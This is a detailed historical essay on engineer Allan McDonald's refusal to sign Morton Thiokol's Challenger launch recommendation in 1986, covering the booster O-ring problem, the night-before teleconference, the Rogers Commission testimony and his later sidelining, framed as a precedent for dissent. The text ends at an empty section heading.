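# Allan McDonald's refusal to sign the Challenger launch recommendation as a precedent for dissent in AI companies

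## The booster joint, the cold and the approval of a launch

Allan McDonald directed the space shuttle's solid-fuel booster motor project at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the motors. On the night of 27 January 1986, he refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch the shuttle Challenger in freezing weather, so his supervisor signed it. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. People still cite the case because McDonald refused to sign before anyone knew how the flight would end, and then told investigators about the dispute. He later became a popular speaker on ethics and decision-making, according to his obituary in The Salt Lake Tribune.

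How well McDonald's refusal serves as a model for others, including AI researchers, depends partly on what he and his colleagues knew about the boosters by the night he refused and partly on what a signature meant in NASA's system.

### How the joint sealed, and how it failed

Each of the shuttle's two boosters burned for about the first two minutes of flight. Thiokol had won the contract for their motors in November 1973, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each motor consisted of four steel segments packed with propellant, which crews stacked and joined at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. At each joint, known as a "field joint", the rim of the upper segment slotted into a groove in the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick and circling the booster, closed the gap between the metal parts. Putty was meant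 to keep the burning gas off the O-rings.

Most of what follows comes from the record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers.

The joint needed gas pressure as well as squeezed rings to seal. When the motor lit, the gas drove the putty towards the first ring, and the air trapped in between pushed the ring across its groove and into the gap. According to the Rogers Commission, this should happen 100 to 200 milliseconds after ignition, because the same pressure was also forcing the joint open. The two metal parts bent away from each other, which engineers called joint rotation, and the gap at the first ring widened by as much as 0.029 inches. It widened fastest at 200 to 300 milliseconds and stopped widening by about 600. If the ring sealed too late, hot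 gas got past it first ("blow-by") and ate away the rubber.

A leak test before launch made it harder for the first ring to seal the joint. Technicians pressurised the space between the two rings. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that this pushed the second ring to the correct side of its groove and the first ring to the wrong side, so at ignition the first ring had to move back 20 or 30 thousandths of an inch before it could seal.

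Cold slowed all of this down. A squashed ring returns to its shape five times as readily at 75°F as at 30°F. Cold also stiffens the grease around the ring and hardens the rubber, which then takes more pressure to push into a gap. McDonald compared the ring to the nylon tyres he used to drive on, which had a flat spot after standing in the cold.

Thiokol had measured part of the effect. In bench tests in early 1985, its engineers compressed a ring between metal plates and then drew the plates apart at roughly the speed of the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Joints at 75°F had held in flight, even though 2.4 seconds is four times as long as the joint took to open, because gas pressure did more of the sealing than the spring of the rubber. Cold also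 made it harder for gas pressure to seal the joint, because a ring that stayed squashed against the walls of its groove left no space for the gas to get behind it and push.

The second ring was a backup for the first, but joint rotation pulled the metal away from it too. Thiokol set out the timing in an August 1985 chart for NASA headquarters, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. For the first 170 milliseconds the second ring would very probably work. From 170 to 330 milliseconds the chances fell, and from 330 to 600 there was a "high probability of no secondary seal capability". The engineers' main fear about cold was that the first ring might seal a fraction of a second late and let gas through when the second ring could no longer stop it.

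In December 1982 NASA's Marshall center reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that it had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. But managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept treating the second ring as a backup in all but extreme cases. McDonald testified that he learned of the classification only in August 1985, about 17 months after he took over the project.

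On 28 January 1986 the air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Investigators estimated that the coldest part of the lowest field joint on the right booster was about 28°F. Puffs of smoke came from that joint within the first second, and flame followed at about 58 seconds. The escaping gas breached the shuttle's external fuel tank.

The Rogers Commission blamed a joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the fit of the segments and the behaviour of the putty. The segments at the failed joint fitted very tightly, with an average gap of about 0.004 inches. In small-scale tests after the accident, rings in a gap of that size failed to seal at 25°F and sealed with no blow-by only at 55°F or above. Rain may also have frozen inside the joint. Other joints on both boosters were about as cold and as tight, and nobody knows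 whether they leaked. The engineers were right about the mechanism, but they could not have calculated beforehand that this joint would fail.

### Two flights and the argument over temperature

Inspectors had found damaged O-rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Thiokol's engineers began to worry about cold after flight 51-C, which launched on 24 January 1985 with its rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then. Gas had leaked past the first ring in two field joints, a problem known as blow-by, and for the first time on any flight heat had reached a second ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, examined the parts and found jet-black grease between the rings over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. It was the worst blow-by anyone had seen in a field joint. That February, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely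 and that the next flight might show the same thing. The Rogers Commission quotes Thiokol's conclusion that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

Flight 61-A launched on 30 October 1985 with its rings at 75°F. Soot again got past the first ring in two field joints, though without eroding it. During the teleconference on 27 January, Thiokol's engineers cited 51-C as evidence against launching Challenger. Someone on the line brought up 61-A and asked why blow-by had happened on a warm day if cold caused it.

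Boisjoly answered that 61-A had much less soot, and that the soot was not as black. He was judging from the hardware he had looked at, and had no figure to support the comparison. So NASA's managers could fairly say, on those two flights, that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive. But 61-A shows only that blow-by can happen without cold. Cold could still make blow-by worse or more frequent, and testing that requires looking at more than two flights.

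Data linking joint damage to cold already existed the night before the launch, but the managers looked only at flights with damage. The seven flights with damaged field joints had ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which on their own show no link to cold. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. Excluding that flight, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones by chance is about 1 in 250.

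That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the temperature dividing cold flights from warm ones was chosen after the fact. A change in the leak check could also explain the damage. From February 1984 crews tested the field joints at 200 pounds per square inch, up from 50 or 100, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But even among the fifteen flights tested at the higher pressure, the commission's flight table shows field-joint damage on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones, so the association with cold remains.

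Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made any such comparison before the launch. It would have made it much harder to call the evidence "inconclusive", though it would not have shown what happens at 26°F, the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch time and 27 degrees colder than any previous launch.

### Boisjoly's memo and the launch constraint

Damage on a warm flight gave the engineers a separate reason for alarm. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April at 75°F. This joint connects the motor to its exhaust nozzle. The first ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, while the prevailing model put the worst case at 0.090. The gas had also begun to erode the second ring, which held.

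On 31 July, Boisjoly sent the memo *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* (1985) to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, with a copy to McDonald. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the second ring could not keep up with the opening gap. If the joint failed, he warned, the result would be loss of human life. He asked for a dedicated team to fix the joint. Boisjoly based his warning on 51-B, so it applied to the joint at any temperature, although the Salt Lake Tribune links the memo to the cold launch of January 1985.

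The memo had some effect, but only inside the company. Boisjoly's boss stamped it "company private", and by Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, few people saw it until he read it to the Rogers Commission in February 1986. The team Boisjoly had asked for held its first formal meeting on 15 August. By 1 October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked for McDonald, had written him a report that began "HELP!" and complained that other departments were obstructing the team. Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. He said so to the other members of the team but, as he later testified, "not to the right people".

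In July 1985, in response to 51-B, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint barred a launch until engineers had either solved the problem or shown why it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight. He described the constraint to the Rogers Commission as a duty to review the latest damage before each flight and confirm that it lay within past experience.

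The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not extended it to the field joint, since the erosion model had just failed and both joints relied on similar analysis. He replied that damage to a second ring was new, and that Marshall had attributed it to a leak check done at too low a pressure, one no longer used for the field joints.

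Admirers of McDonald's refusal tend to leave out that on 10 December 1985 he wrote to Marshall asking it to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, including the one carrying the launch constraint. His letter admitted that a full solution was some time off and enclosed Thiokol's plan for reaching one. The request had started at Marshall, where the director of engineering wanted old items closed. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the case for closure, explained to the commission why he had proposed closing an unsolved problem: "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the idea, but Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, by mistake according to him. Seven weeks before the launch, McDonald was therefore working within a system that flew with known O-ring damage, and his refusal on 27 January applied only to a launch far colder than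 any before it.

### Who approved a launch

NASA cleared each flight through four levels of review. At Level IV, the lowest, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Level III was NASA's project managers, including Mulloy at Marshall, who managed the boosters. Level II was the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Johnson Space Center in Houston. At Level I, NASA headquarters, the associate administrator Jesse Moore chaired a final review about two weeks before launch. A management team then met again the day before the scheduled launch, and Moore polled the contractors aloud on whether they were ready.

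Warnings about the O-rings lost detail as they moved up through NASA's management. After 51-C, Marshall's review in February 1985 received an 18-page briefing on the rings that listed low temperature as a factor. By the Level I review on 21 February, the briefing had shrunk to one chart, which did not include temperature. The Rogers Commission found that neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the launch constraint or its six waivers when they cleared Challenger for launch.

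Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for space booster programmes and McDonald's immediate supervisor, signed the certificate of flight readiness for that launch on 9 January 1986. He and Mulloy signed a further endorsement on 15 January, the day of the Level I review. Neither document mentioned the O-rings.

McDonald was 48 and had spent his whole career at Thiokol. He joined in 1959 with a degree in chemical engineering from Montana State University, and first designed insulation for the Minuteman missile. He then worked on flight tests, propellant development and several other missile programmes before becoming director of the shuttle motor project in March 1984. Signing approvals was a routine part of that job. He chaired the board that reviewed defects in the most critical motor hardware, and every such part needed his signature before it could fly.

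McDonald and Kilminster took turns going to Kennedy for launches. Kilminster had gone for the previous flight, so McDonald went for Challenger's. As Thiokol's senior representative there, he had to answer for the company when Moore took his poll.

It was less clear who had to sign a late approval. Mulloy testified that Kilminster signed all flight readiness documents. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that Kilminster usually signed for the formal reviews, but that the parties had settled anything that came up afterwards verbally. He could not recall NASA ever asking for a signed document at that stage. He assumed that if it did, he would sign, as the company's senior representative on site.

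## The night of 27 January 1986: what McDonald refused and what he said

Most of the evidence for what McDonald said that night comes from McDonald himself. *Notes from January 27, 1986* (McDonald, 1986) describes the evening in 14 pages, which he signed on 13 February, 16 days after the accident. He testified to the Rogers Commission on 14 and 25 February, and NASA's managers gave their side on the 26th. Seven people had died after the launch decision, so everyone giving an account had reason to remember it in their own favour. Their accounts still agree on most of what happened.

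### Ebeling's call and the 53°F recommendation

NASA called off a launch attempt at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January because of crosswinds, and reset the launch for 9:38 the next morning. A Marshall manager then asked Thiokol whether the forecast cold was a concern. By about 2:30 p.m. Florida time, Robert Ebeling had gathered the engineers in Utah, who had heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight.

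Ebeling called McDonald at about 4 p.m. McDonald got him a newer forecast of 22°F around dawn and 26°F at launch. He told Ebeling to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, "because it should be an engineering decision not program management". McDonald was a programme manager, and he wrote in his notes that he did not feel in a position to make the assessment. He asked the engineers to name the lowest temperature they would accept and to support it with data. He then asked Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy to set up a teleconference.

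The call began at about 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. McDonald sat in a room at Kennedy with Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, and Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz. The engineers had so little time to prepare that they wrote many of their charts by hand, and the last ones reached Kennedy by fax at about 9:30. Lund concluded that Challenger should not fly until its O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

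George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Newspapers later quoted him as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the quote was out of context, but that he might have used some of those words when warning that a 53°F limit could delay launches until April. He asked Joseph Kilminster, McDonald's supervisor, for a recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice.

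Mulloy's technical complaint was reasonable, because nobody had calculated that the joint would fail below 53°F. That was the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight, and Thiokol itself had accepted further flights after it. McDonald did not defend the number either. He told the commission that he could see why NASA "took issue with the 53", but not why it would accept anything below 40.

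### The remark about the second ring

McDonald said he spoke twice before the caucus. He first objected when NASA cited a 36°F test firing that had shown no blow-by. Crews had filled the holes in that motor's putty by hand, which they did not do before a launch, and the motor had stood in a heated building until about six hours before the test. Mulloy remembered hearing nothing from McDonald until the second remark, just before Thiokol left the line.

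In that remark, McDonald said that low temperatures were "in the direction of badness for both O-rings". He added that the effect would be worse for the first ring, because the leak test had left only the second in position to seal. He wanted the engineers to consider this when choosing a minimum temperature.

Several people thought McDonald's remark supported the case for launch. Hardy testified that he "clearly interpreted this as a somewhat positive statement". Mulloy also thought it supportive, though he did not think McDonald was recommending a launch. Even Roger Boisjoly, who knew the joint as well as anyone, had what he called "a flash of confusion" before he saw the point. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president who ran Thiokol's Utah operations, told the Rogers Commission that the remark was the main reason for the caucus. The managers then argued for launching partly on the grounds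 that the second ring was in position to seal.

McDonald called his remark a "good news-bad news comment" and said he would be surprised if anyone had read it as support. His notes, written before Hardy and Mulloy gave their public account of the remark, contain both halves of it, so he probably said both, but he seems to have put it badly. The reversal cannot be blamed mainly on him, because Hardy and Mulloy had already argued that the second ring would seal, and Mulloy recalled McDonald referring to Hardy's point.

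Rogers, the chairman, asked McDonald whether he had made his opposition clear by then. McDonald replied, "Well, I never said I was opposed to the launch." Thiokol was still recommending against launch at that point and McDonald agreed, so his answer is less damaging than it sounds. But it was Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, who had argued against launching, while McDonald had added two technical comments.

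### The caucus

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus lasted about half an hour. Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who headed the space division) and about ten engineers took part. According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying that they had to make a management decision.

Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint on a pad. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the coldest flight and from the warm one that NASA had cited against him. Each man stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading the managers.

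Mason was reassured by bench tests in which a ring still sealed after technicians had cut 0.125 inches out of it, about three times the erosion on the coldest flight. But the gap in the test rig was fixed, so the tests did not show how late a cold ring would seal in a joint that was opening. Mason conceded to the commission that Thiokol could not quantify that delay.

In Boisjoly's account, Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason explained that the data could not settle the question, so someone had to use judgement. He polled only the managers, and they agreed to launch. Mason believed that some of the engineers agreed too, but when Rogers asked whether any engineer had said he had changed his mind, Mason answered, "Not per se, no." Asked whether he had put pressure on a subordinate, Mason said, "I hope not, but it could be interpreted that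 way."

### Proving that it would fail

Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its motors were ready to fly. Lund said he changed his mind because Marshall reversed that demand that night. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", he testified, and he could not. He said it took him several days to notice the switch. McDonald noticed a difference during the call, because at earlier reviews Marshall had made him justify flying with even very minor defects. He took the change as pressure.

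The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, raised this problem with Boisjoly. The two boosters had six field joints between them, and five held. If Boisjoly had "proved" beforehand that cold would make the joints fail, he would have been wrong about five of the six. Feynman suggested to him that "the probability had been increased to a point where it was intolerable", and Boisjoly agreed. He could not honestly have claimed more than that. An engineer with that sort of evidence can win if the other side has to show that the launch is safe, but will nearly always lose if he has to show that it will fail.

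Mulloy denied any reversal. He said he tested every recommendation against its data, whether it favoured launching or not, and that this one "didn't hang together". He does not seem to have tested the second recommendation in the same way. When Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching, Reinartz asked for comments and, by Mulloy's account, there were none. McDonald recognised nothing new in Kilminster's reasons.

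The next morning another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch with so much ice on the pad. The Rogers Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous and ruled out ice as a cause of the accident, but found that NASA again "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe". It criticized Thiokol more harshly, concluding that the managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that anyone had discussed the schedule during the caucus.

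### Forty degrees, or the afternoon

During the caucus, McDonald argued at Kennedy with Mulloy and Reinartz about the temperatures for which the motor was qualified. Reinartz had said during the call that the range was 40 to 90°F. McDonald doubted that anyone had qualified every part of the motor down to 40, but thought NASA should at least respect its own limit. Mulloy replied that the limit applied only to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be about 55°F. McDonald called that ridiculous, because such a large mass of propellant cools so slowly that the motor could stand in bitter cold for hours and still meet the limit.

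Mulloy was right about the wording of the specification. McDonald told the commission that he had since checked it and that the 40°F figure did refer to the propellant, which he thought was an oversight. He had also learned of a broader requirement that the shuttle be able to launch in air temperatures from 31 to 99°F. The 26°F forecast was below that range too, and McDonald knew of no tests or analysis showing that the O-rings would work at such temperatures.

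McDonald also suggested waiting until late afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F. The managers told him NASA had already rejected this because of weather or visibility at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic. An afternoon launch would still have been colder than Lund's limit. McDonald supposed the caucus was taking so long because the engineers were working out a lower limit, which he expected to be 40°F.

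### The refusal

Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. Kilminster said that the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. According to Mulloy and Hardy, nobody did. Boisjoly, listening in Utah, thought that managers had the right to hear an engineer out and then decide, and that he had done all he could. McDonald did not speak up either. He did not record Reinartz's question in his notes. He had not heard Boisjoly and Thompson arguing in the caucus, and he testified that he thought the engineers might have re-examined their data and decided that the launch was "probably okay".

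Someone at Marshall, probably Hardy, asked for the recommendation in writing. According to his notes, McDonald told Mulloy that he "would not sign the letter" and that it would have to come from the plant in Utah. Kilminster said he would send it that night.

Mulloy testified that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such papers. This is compatible with McDonald's account. McDonald described a request for a signed document, which he assumed he would have to sign, and he refused without having been told to sign it. Mulloy's answer does not establish whether he heard McDonald refuse.

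McDonald also corrected newspaper reports that his supervisor had overruled him. "I chose not to sign that," he testified. "He didn't overrule me." He gave the same reason he had given Ebeling that afternoon, that the decision and the recommendation should come from the engineers who understood the problem and had the data. In this account he was refusing to vouch for a judgement that was not his to make, which is narrower than declaring the launch unsafe. His refusal did not stop the launch recommendation, which needed only Kilminster's signature.

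### Three reasons to postpone

McDonald made his strongest objections after refusing to sign, while he and the NASA managers waited for the fax. He said he did not feel good about the recommendation and could not understand why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F. Nobody answered when he said that if anything happened, he would not want to be the person explaining to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified range.

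He then said that if he were launch director, he would cancel the launch for three reasons. The first was the O-rings. The second was a storm at sea. The ships meant to recover the spent boosters faced 30-foot waves and 70-knot gusts and were heading for shore. They would be out of position by morning, so NASA would probably lose the parachutes and other parts. The third was ice on the launch pad, whose effects he could not predict. The managers told him that these were not his problems. He answered that the three together should be more than enough to delay the launch, and the managers agreed to pass his concerns on in an "advisory capacity".

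Mulloy's testimony supports much of this. He remembered the argument over 40°F and confirmed that McDonald had raised the ships and the ice as further reasons to delay if the cold was not enough. He could not recall which parts of the conversation came during the caucus and which came after it.

McDonald's own accounts differ slightly on when he made the remark about a board of inquiry. In the testimony of 14 February that the commission's report quotes, it follows directly from the argument during the caucus. His notes and his testimony of 25 February place it after Thiokol's reversal. The later time is more likely, since he was asking how NASA could accept a recommendation that it did not receive until Thiokol had reversed its position. The substance of the remark is the same in all three accounts.

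The fax, signed by Kilminster, arrived at 11:27 according to McDonald's notes, or about 11:45 in the commission's chronology. McDonald was surprised that it recommended launching on 28 January without setting a minimum temperature. He had asked the engineers for one that afternoon.

### Why the objection stopped at Marshall

The officials who decided on the launch could have heard about the dispute early in the evening. In a first, shorter call at 5:45 p.m., which McDonald missed, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, advised Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. Reinartz told the commission that he himself decided not to. At around 7 p.m. he and Mulloy told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about Thiokol's concern, but Lucas was outside the chain of command for launches.

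At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the recovery ships. McDonald was at the fax machine when the call began, and returned to hear them discussing whether the programme could afford to lose about a million dollars' worth of parachutes and other hardware. They also briefly discussed the ice. McDonald assumed that they had covered the O-rings before he came in, but Mulloy testified that he had not mentioned the discussion with Thiokol. Aldrich therefore heard about two of McDonald's three reasons, the recovery ships and the ice, but not about the danger that the booster O-rings posed to the crew.

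Mulloy argued in his defence that his own level of management had resolved the matter. The launch broke no formal temperature rule for the joint and needed no waiver. Thiokol had reversed itself and now officially supported the launch, and nobody had dissented from the reversal on the call, so there was no disagreement between contractor and NASA left to report. Lucas heard at about 5 a.m. that the issue was settled, and saw Kilminster's fax. He and Hardy both said later that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were against it.

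David Acheson, another member of the commission, asked McDonald whether he had thought of taking his concerns to Aldrich, Lucas or Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. McDonald replied that he had been "absolutely positive" they would hear about them, because he had told Mulloy and Reinartz and that was how the system worked. During the launch he sat in the control centre at a monitor next to Marshall's.

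Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if he had known of the 53°F limit, "we wouldn't have launched".

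## Disclosure, demotion and the dispute over the lesson

### The closed session of 10 February

Thirteen days after the accident, the Rogers Commission still did not know that Thiokol had at first recommended against the launch. It met in closed session in Washington on 10 February because The New York Times had just reported on internal NASA memos about O-ring damage. William Rogers opened by asking NASA's officials to volunteer what they knew, so that the commission would not "have to ask for everything in advance". McDonald was one of four people there from Thiokol, and he was not on the agenda.

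According to the commission's transcript, Sally Ride asked whether NASA had any internal documents about the O-rings in cold weather. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, mentioned test results. William Lucas, Marshall's director, then reminded him of a discussion with Thiokol shortly before the launch. Mulloy said Thiokol had pointed out that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight. But after the discussion, he said, "we all concluded that there was no problem with the predicted temperatures", and Thiokol had sent him a document to that effect. He left out Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Partway through this exchange, Rogers asked McDonald whether he had been at the meeting, and McDonald said only that he had.

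The commission moved on to ice, leak tests and its travel plans. Then Mulloy told Rogers that McDonald "wanted to make a point". McDonald said that Thiokol had called the meeting, sent charts to Marshall and Kennedy, and recommended not launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to stand up and repeat this more loudly, because he was not sure everyone had understood.

Rogers asked if Thiokol had recommended against the launch and never changed its mind. "No, I did not say that," McDonald replied. "We did change our mind afterwards." He conceded that much of the data was inconclusive but maintained that the forecast was too far outside Thiokol's experience. He could not explain the reversal, because he had been in Florida during the caucus.

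That day, McDonald told the commission that his boss, Joseph Kilminster, had signed the fax, but the published transcript doesn't mention McDonald's own refusal to sign. He had the faxed charts from before and after the caucus with him, so the commission could check his account of the two recommendations.

Mulloy's summary was misleading, but the transcript does not establish whether he meant to mislead. His director had prompted him to bring up the teleconference, another Marshall manager had mentioned it at the first hearing, and Mulloy himself drew Rogers's attention to McDonald. When a commissioner asked how cold Thiokol had expected the rings to be, Mulloy answered 29°F.

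### From hearsay to a finding

Rogers called McDonald's statement hearsay because it described a decision that other people had made, and he said he wanted to question those people.

He did so at Kennedy Space Center on 14 February, again in closed session. The commission's record of that day begins with its executive director reading McDonald's words aloud. Rogers first said that nobody needed to take an oath, then changed his mind and swore in nine witnesses from Thiokol, including McDonald, Boisjoly and the four managers who had made the decision. Mulloy spoke first. He reported Lund's recommendation against launching below 53°F and Kilminster's unwillingness to go against it, neither of which he had mentioned four days earlier.

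At Kennedy, McDonald also told the commission for the first time that he had kept objecting after Thiokol reversed itself. He repeated this, and his account of refusing to sign, in public testimony under oath on 25 February. When three days of public hearings ended, Rogers called NASA's decision-making process "clearly flawed" and said it served to "eliminate the element of good judgment and common sense". Lucas and four colleagues responded at a press conference in Alabama the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*. Lucas said, "I do not view the process to be flawed."

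In its final report, which went to President Reagan in June, the commission found that the decision to launch was flawed. The people who made it did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's first recommendation, or the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers changed position. The commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. McDonald's disclosure had led the commission to look into Thiokol's first recommendation and the engineers' opposition.

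### "Punished for being right"

McDonald had been working full time on the failure analysis at Marshall when he testified in February. Soon after the session at Kennedy, Thiokol took him off that work, removed him as director of the motor project and assigned him to scheduling. His staff went to a manager who had once worked for him, and for a while McDonald reported to that manager too. A new general manager, Ed Dorsey, later made him "director of special projects", still without his staff.

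He described all this to the commission in a closed session on 2 May. According to the transcript, Thiokol also did not let him return to Marshall, on the grounds that this would not be in either party's interest. He no longer received some of the failure data and heard about it in the hallway instead. When the company presented Marshall with possible repairs, including one that was his idea, nobody asked him to come.

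Rogers asked McDonald whether he had in effect been "punished for being right", and McDonald said, "I feel I was." Boisjoly still worked on the seals, with the title of seal coordinator, but the company had sidelined him in dealings with NASA. He called retaliation "a distinct possibility".

Kilminster attributed the changes to a reorganisation of Thiokol's whole shuttle programme, which he said had changed his own assignment as well. He said he knew of no demotion. Some of the testimony supported him. Arnold Thompson, who had argued against the launch as hard as Boisjoly, kept his job. Robert Ebeling, the manager who had first alerted McDonald to the engineers' worries about the cold, lost control of the seal team and complained to Dorsey. Dorsey replied that Ebeling had more work than he could handle while other managers had too little, which made sense to Ebeling at the time.

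McDonald told Rogers, "I was not demoted," but said the company had taken away his people and given him "a more menial job". When Rogers said that it sounded like a demotion, McDonald answered, "I felt like it."

The best evidence on the motive came from Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, who appeared before the House science committee on 17 June. He said the company believed that McDonald, who had spoken "candidly, but harshly" about NASA, should work where he was less likely to deal with the agency. Thiokol needed to avoid friction with NASA during the redesign. Similar concerns applied to Boisjoly. Locke denied intending to punish them and said the company had been insensitive to how its actions would look. But by Locke's own account, Thiokol moved McDonald because of what he had told investigators. Whether the company meant to hurt him or to keep a customer happy, McDonald lost his staff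 and his part in the investigation.

The record does not show that NASA asked for this. McDonald said Dorsey had not mentioned any such request, and Ed Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace group, denied there had been one.

McDonald described a confrontation with Mulloy at Thiokol's Utah plant around 17 March. He said Mulloy slammed the door and demanded to know why McDonald was giving information to the commission without going through his own management and NASA. Mulloy said he shook McDonald's hand and asked, out of curiosity, why McDonald had never raised his concerns about the launch with his managers or with Mulloy. Mulloy told the commission it was "not a fact" that McDonald had continued to protest after the teleconference. That is hard to reconcile with Mulloy's February testimony, which had supported much of McDonald's account.

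Rogers told the witnesses that they could come to the commission directly whenever they wanted. McDonald had already done so a week earlier, when he sent two of its members and staff his own conclusions about the cause of the accident. He thought Marshall was playing down temperature in favour of assembly faults, even though the seals in Marshall's own tests had failed every time at 25°F and held every time at 55°F or above. Rogers called the treatment of McDonald "shocking", asked Kilminster to tell Thiokol's management so, and said that men like McDonald should be promoted.

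### What Congress did, and what it did not do

Some accounts say that an act of Congress gave McDonald his job back, but the congressional record does not support this. On 14 May Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced House Joint Resolution 634, which would have banned NASA contracts for Thiokol until there was a determination about the whistleblowers. The Congressional Record Index's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists the resolution and remarks about it on 14 and 20 May, but no vote. To become law, the resolution had to pass both chambers and then go to the president. Even if it had passed, the measure as indexed would have banned contracts without ordering anyone's reinstatement.

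The threat was still serious because Thiokol depended on NASA, and it was one of several. More than 30 Democratic senators signed a letter of protest, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Locke made things worse by telling The Wall Street Journal that the situation would be different once the commission had reported, because the company paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping". Slade Gorton, the Republican who chaired the Senate's space subcommittee, said he would be "extremely concerned" if this meant action against the two engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that Garrison then met Gorton and a Democratic colleague to deny any punishment, and that both senators had reservations afterward.

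By 17 June McDonald was sitting beside Locke at the House hearing as director of the task force that would lead the redesign of the joint, a new position rather than his old one. Locke apologised for his remarks to the newspaper. He also promised that Thiokol would give any employee who disagreed with its final recommendation on the joint a way to take that view directly to NASA and to an outside oversight committee. Political pressure is the most likely reason for McDonald's return, since the company had been keeping him away from NASA only six weeks earlier.

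### The redesign and two careers

McDonald's task force had earlier work to build on. Mulloy told the commission on 10 February that in July 1985 he had ordered thicker steel for new motor cases, so that machinists could cut a "capture feature" into them. This lip grips the other half of the joint and limits how far it opens. The first of those parts were due in August 1986.

When the shuttle flew again in September 1988, its redesigned booster joint had a capture feature, a third O-ring, heaters, and a bonded flap of rubber insulation in place of the putty. Marshall had ordered the steel for the capture feature, the main structural repair, six months before the accident but kept flying the old joint. McDonald stayed with Thiokol until he retired in 2001.

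Boisjoly had a much harder time. He writes in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that Garrison had ordered the company to keep him isolated from NASA, and that this was done so subtly that he did not notice at first. His title let Thiokol say he was coordinating the new seal, but in practice the company cut him off from the main redesign. He had seen a division between engineers and managers even before the session of 14 February, for which he had about two hours to prepare his notes while the managers had the company's publications department make professional slides.

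Roger Boisjoly left Thiokol, lectured about ethics and worked as a forensic engineer. In *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*, Pennisi describes him as ostracised while he tried to start several new careers. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. The commission and the senators had defended both him and McDonald, but only McDonald was given a leading role in the booster redesign. McDonald's career is therefore weak evidence that a dissenter, even one with unusually powerful support, can expect to recover.

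### A mistake or misconduct

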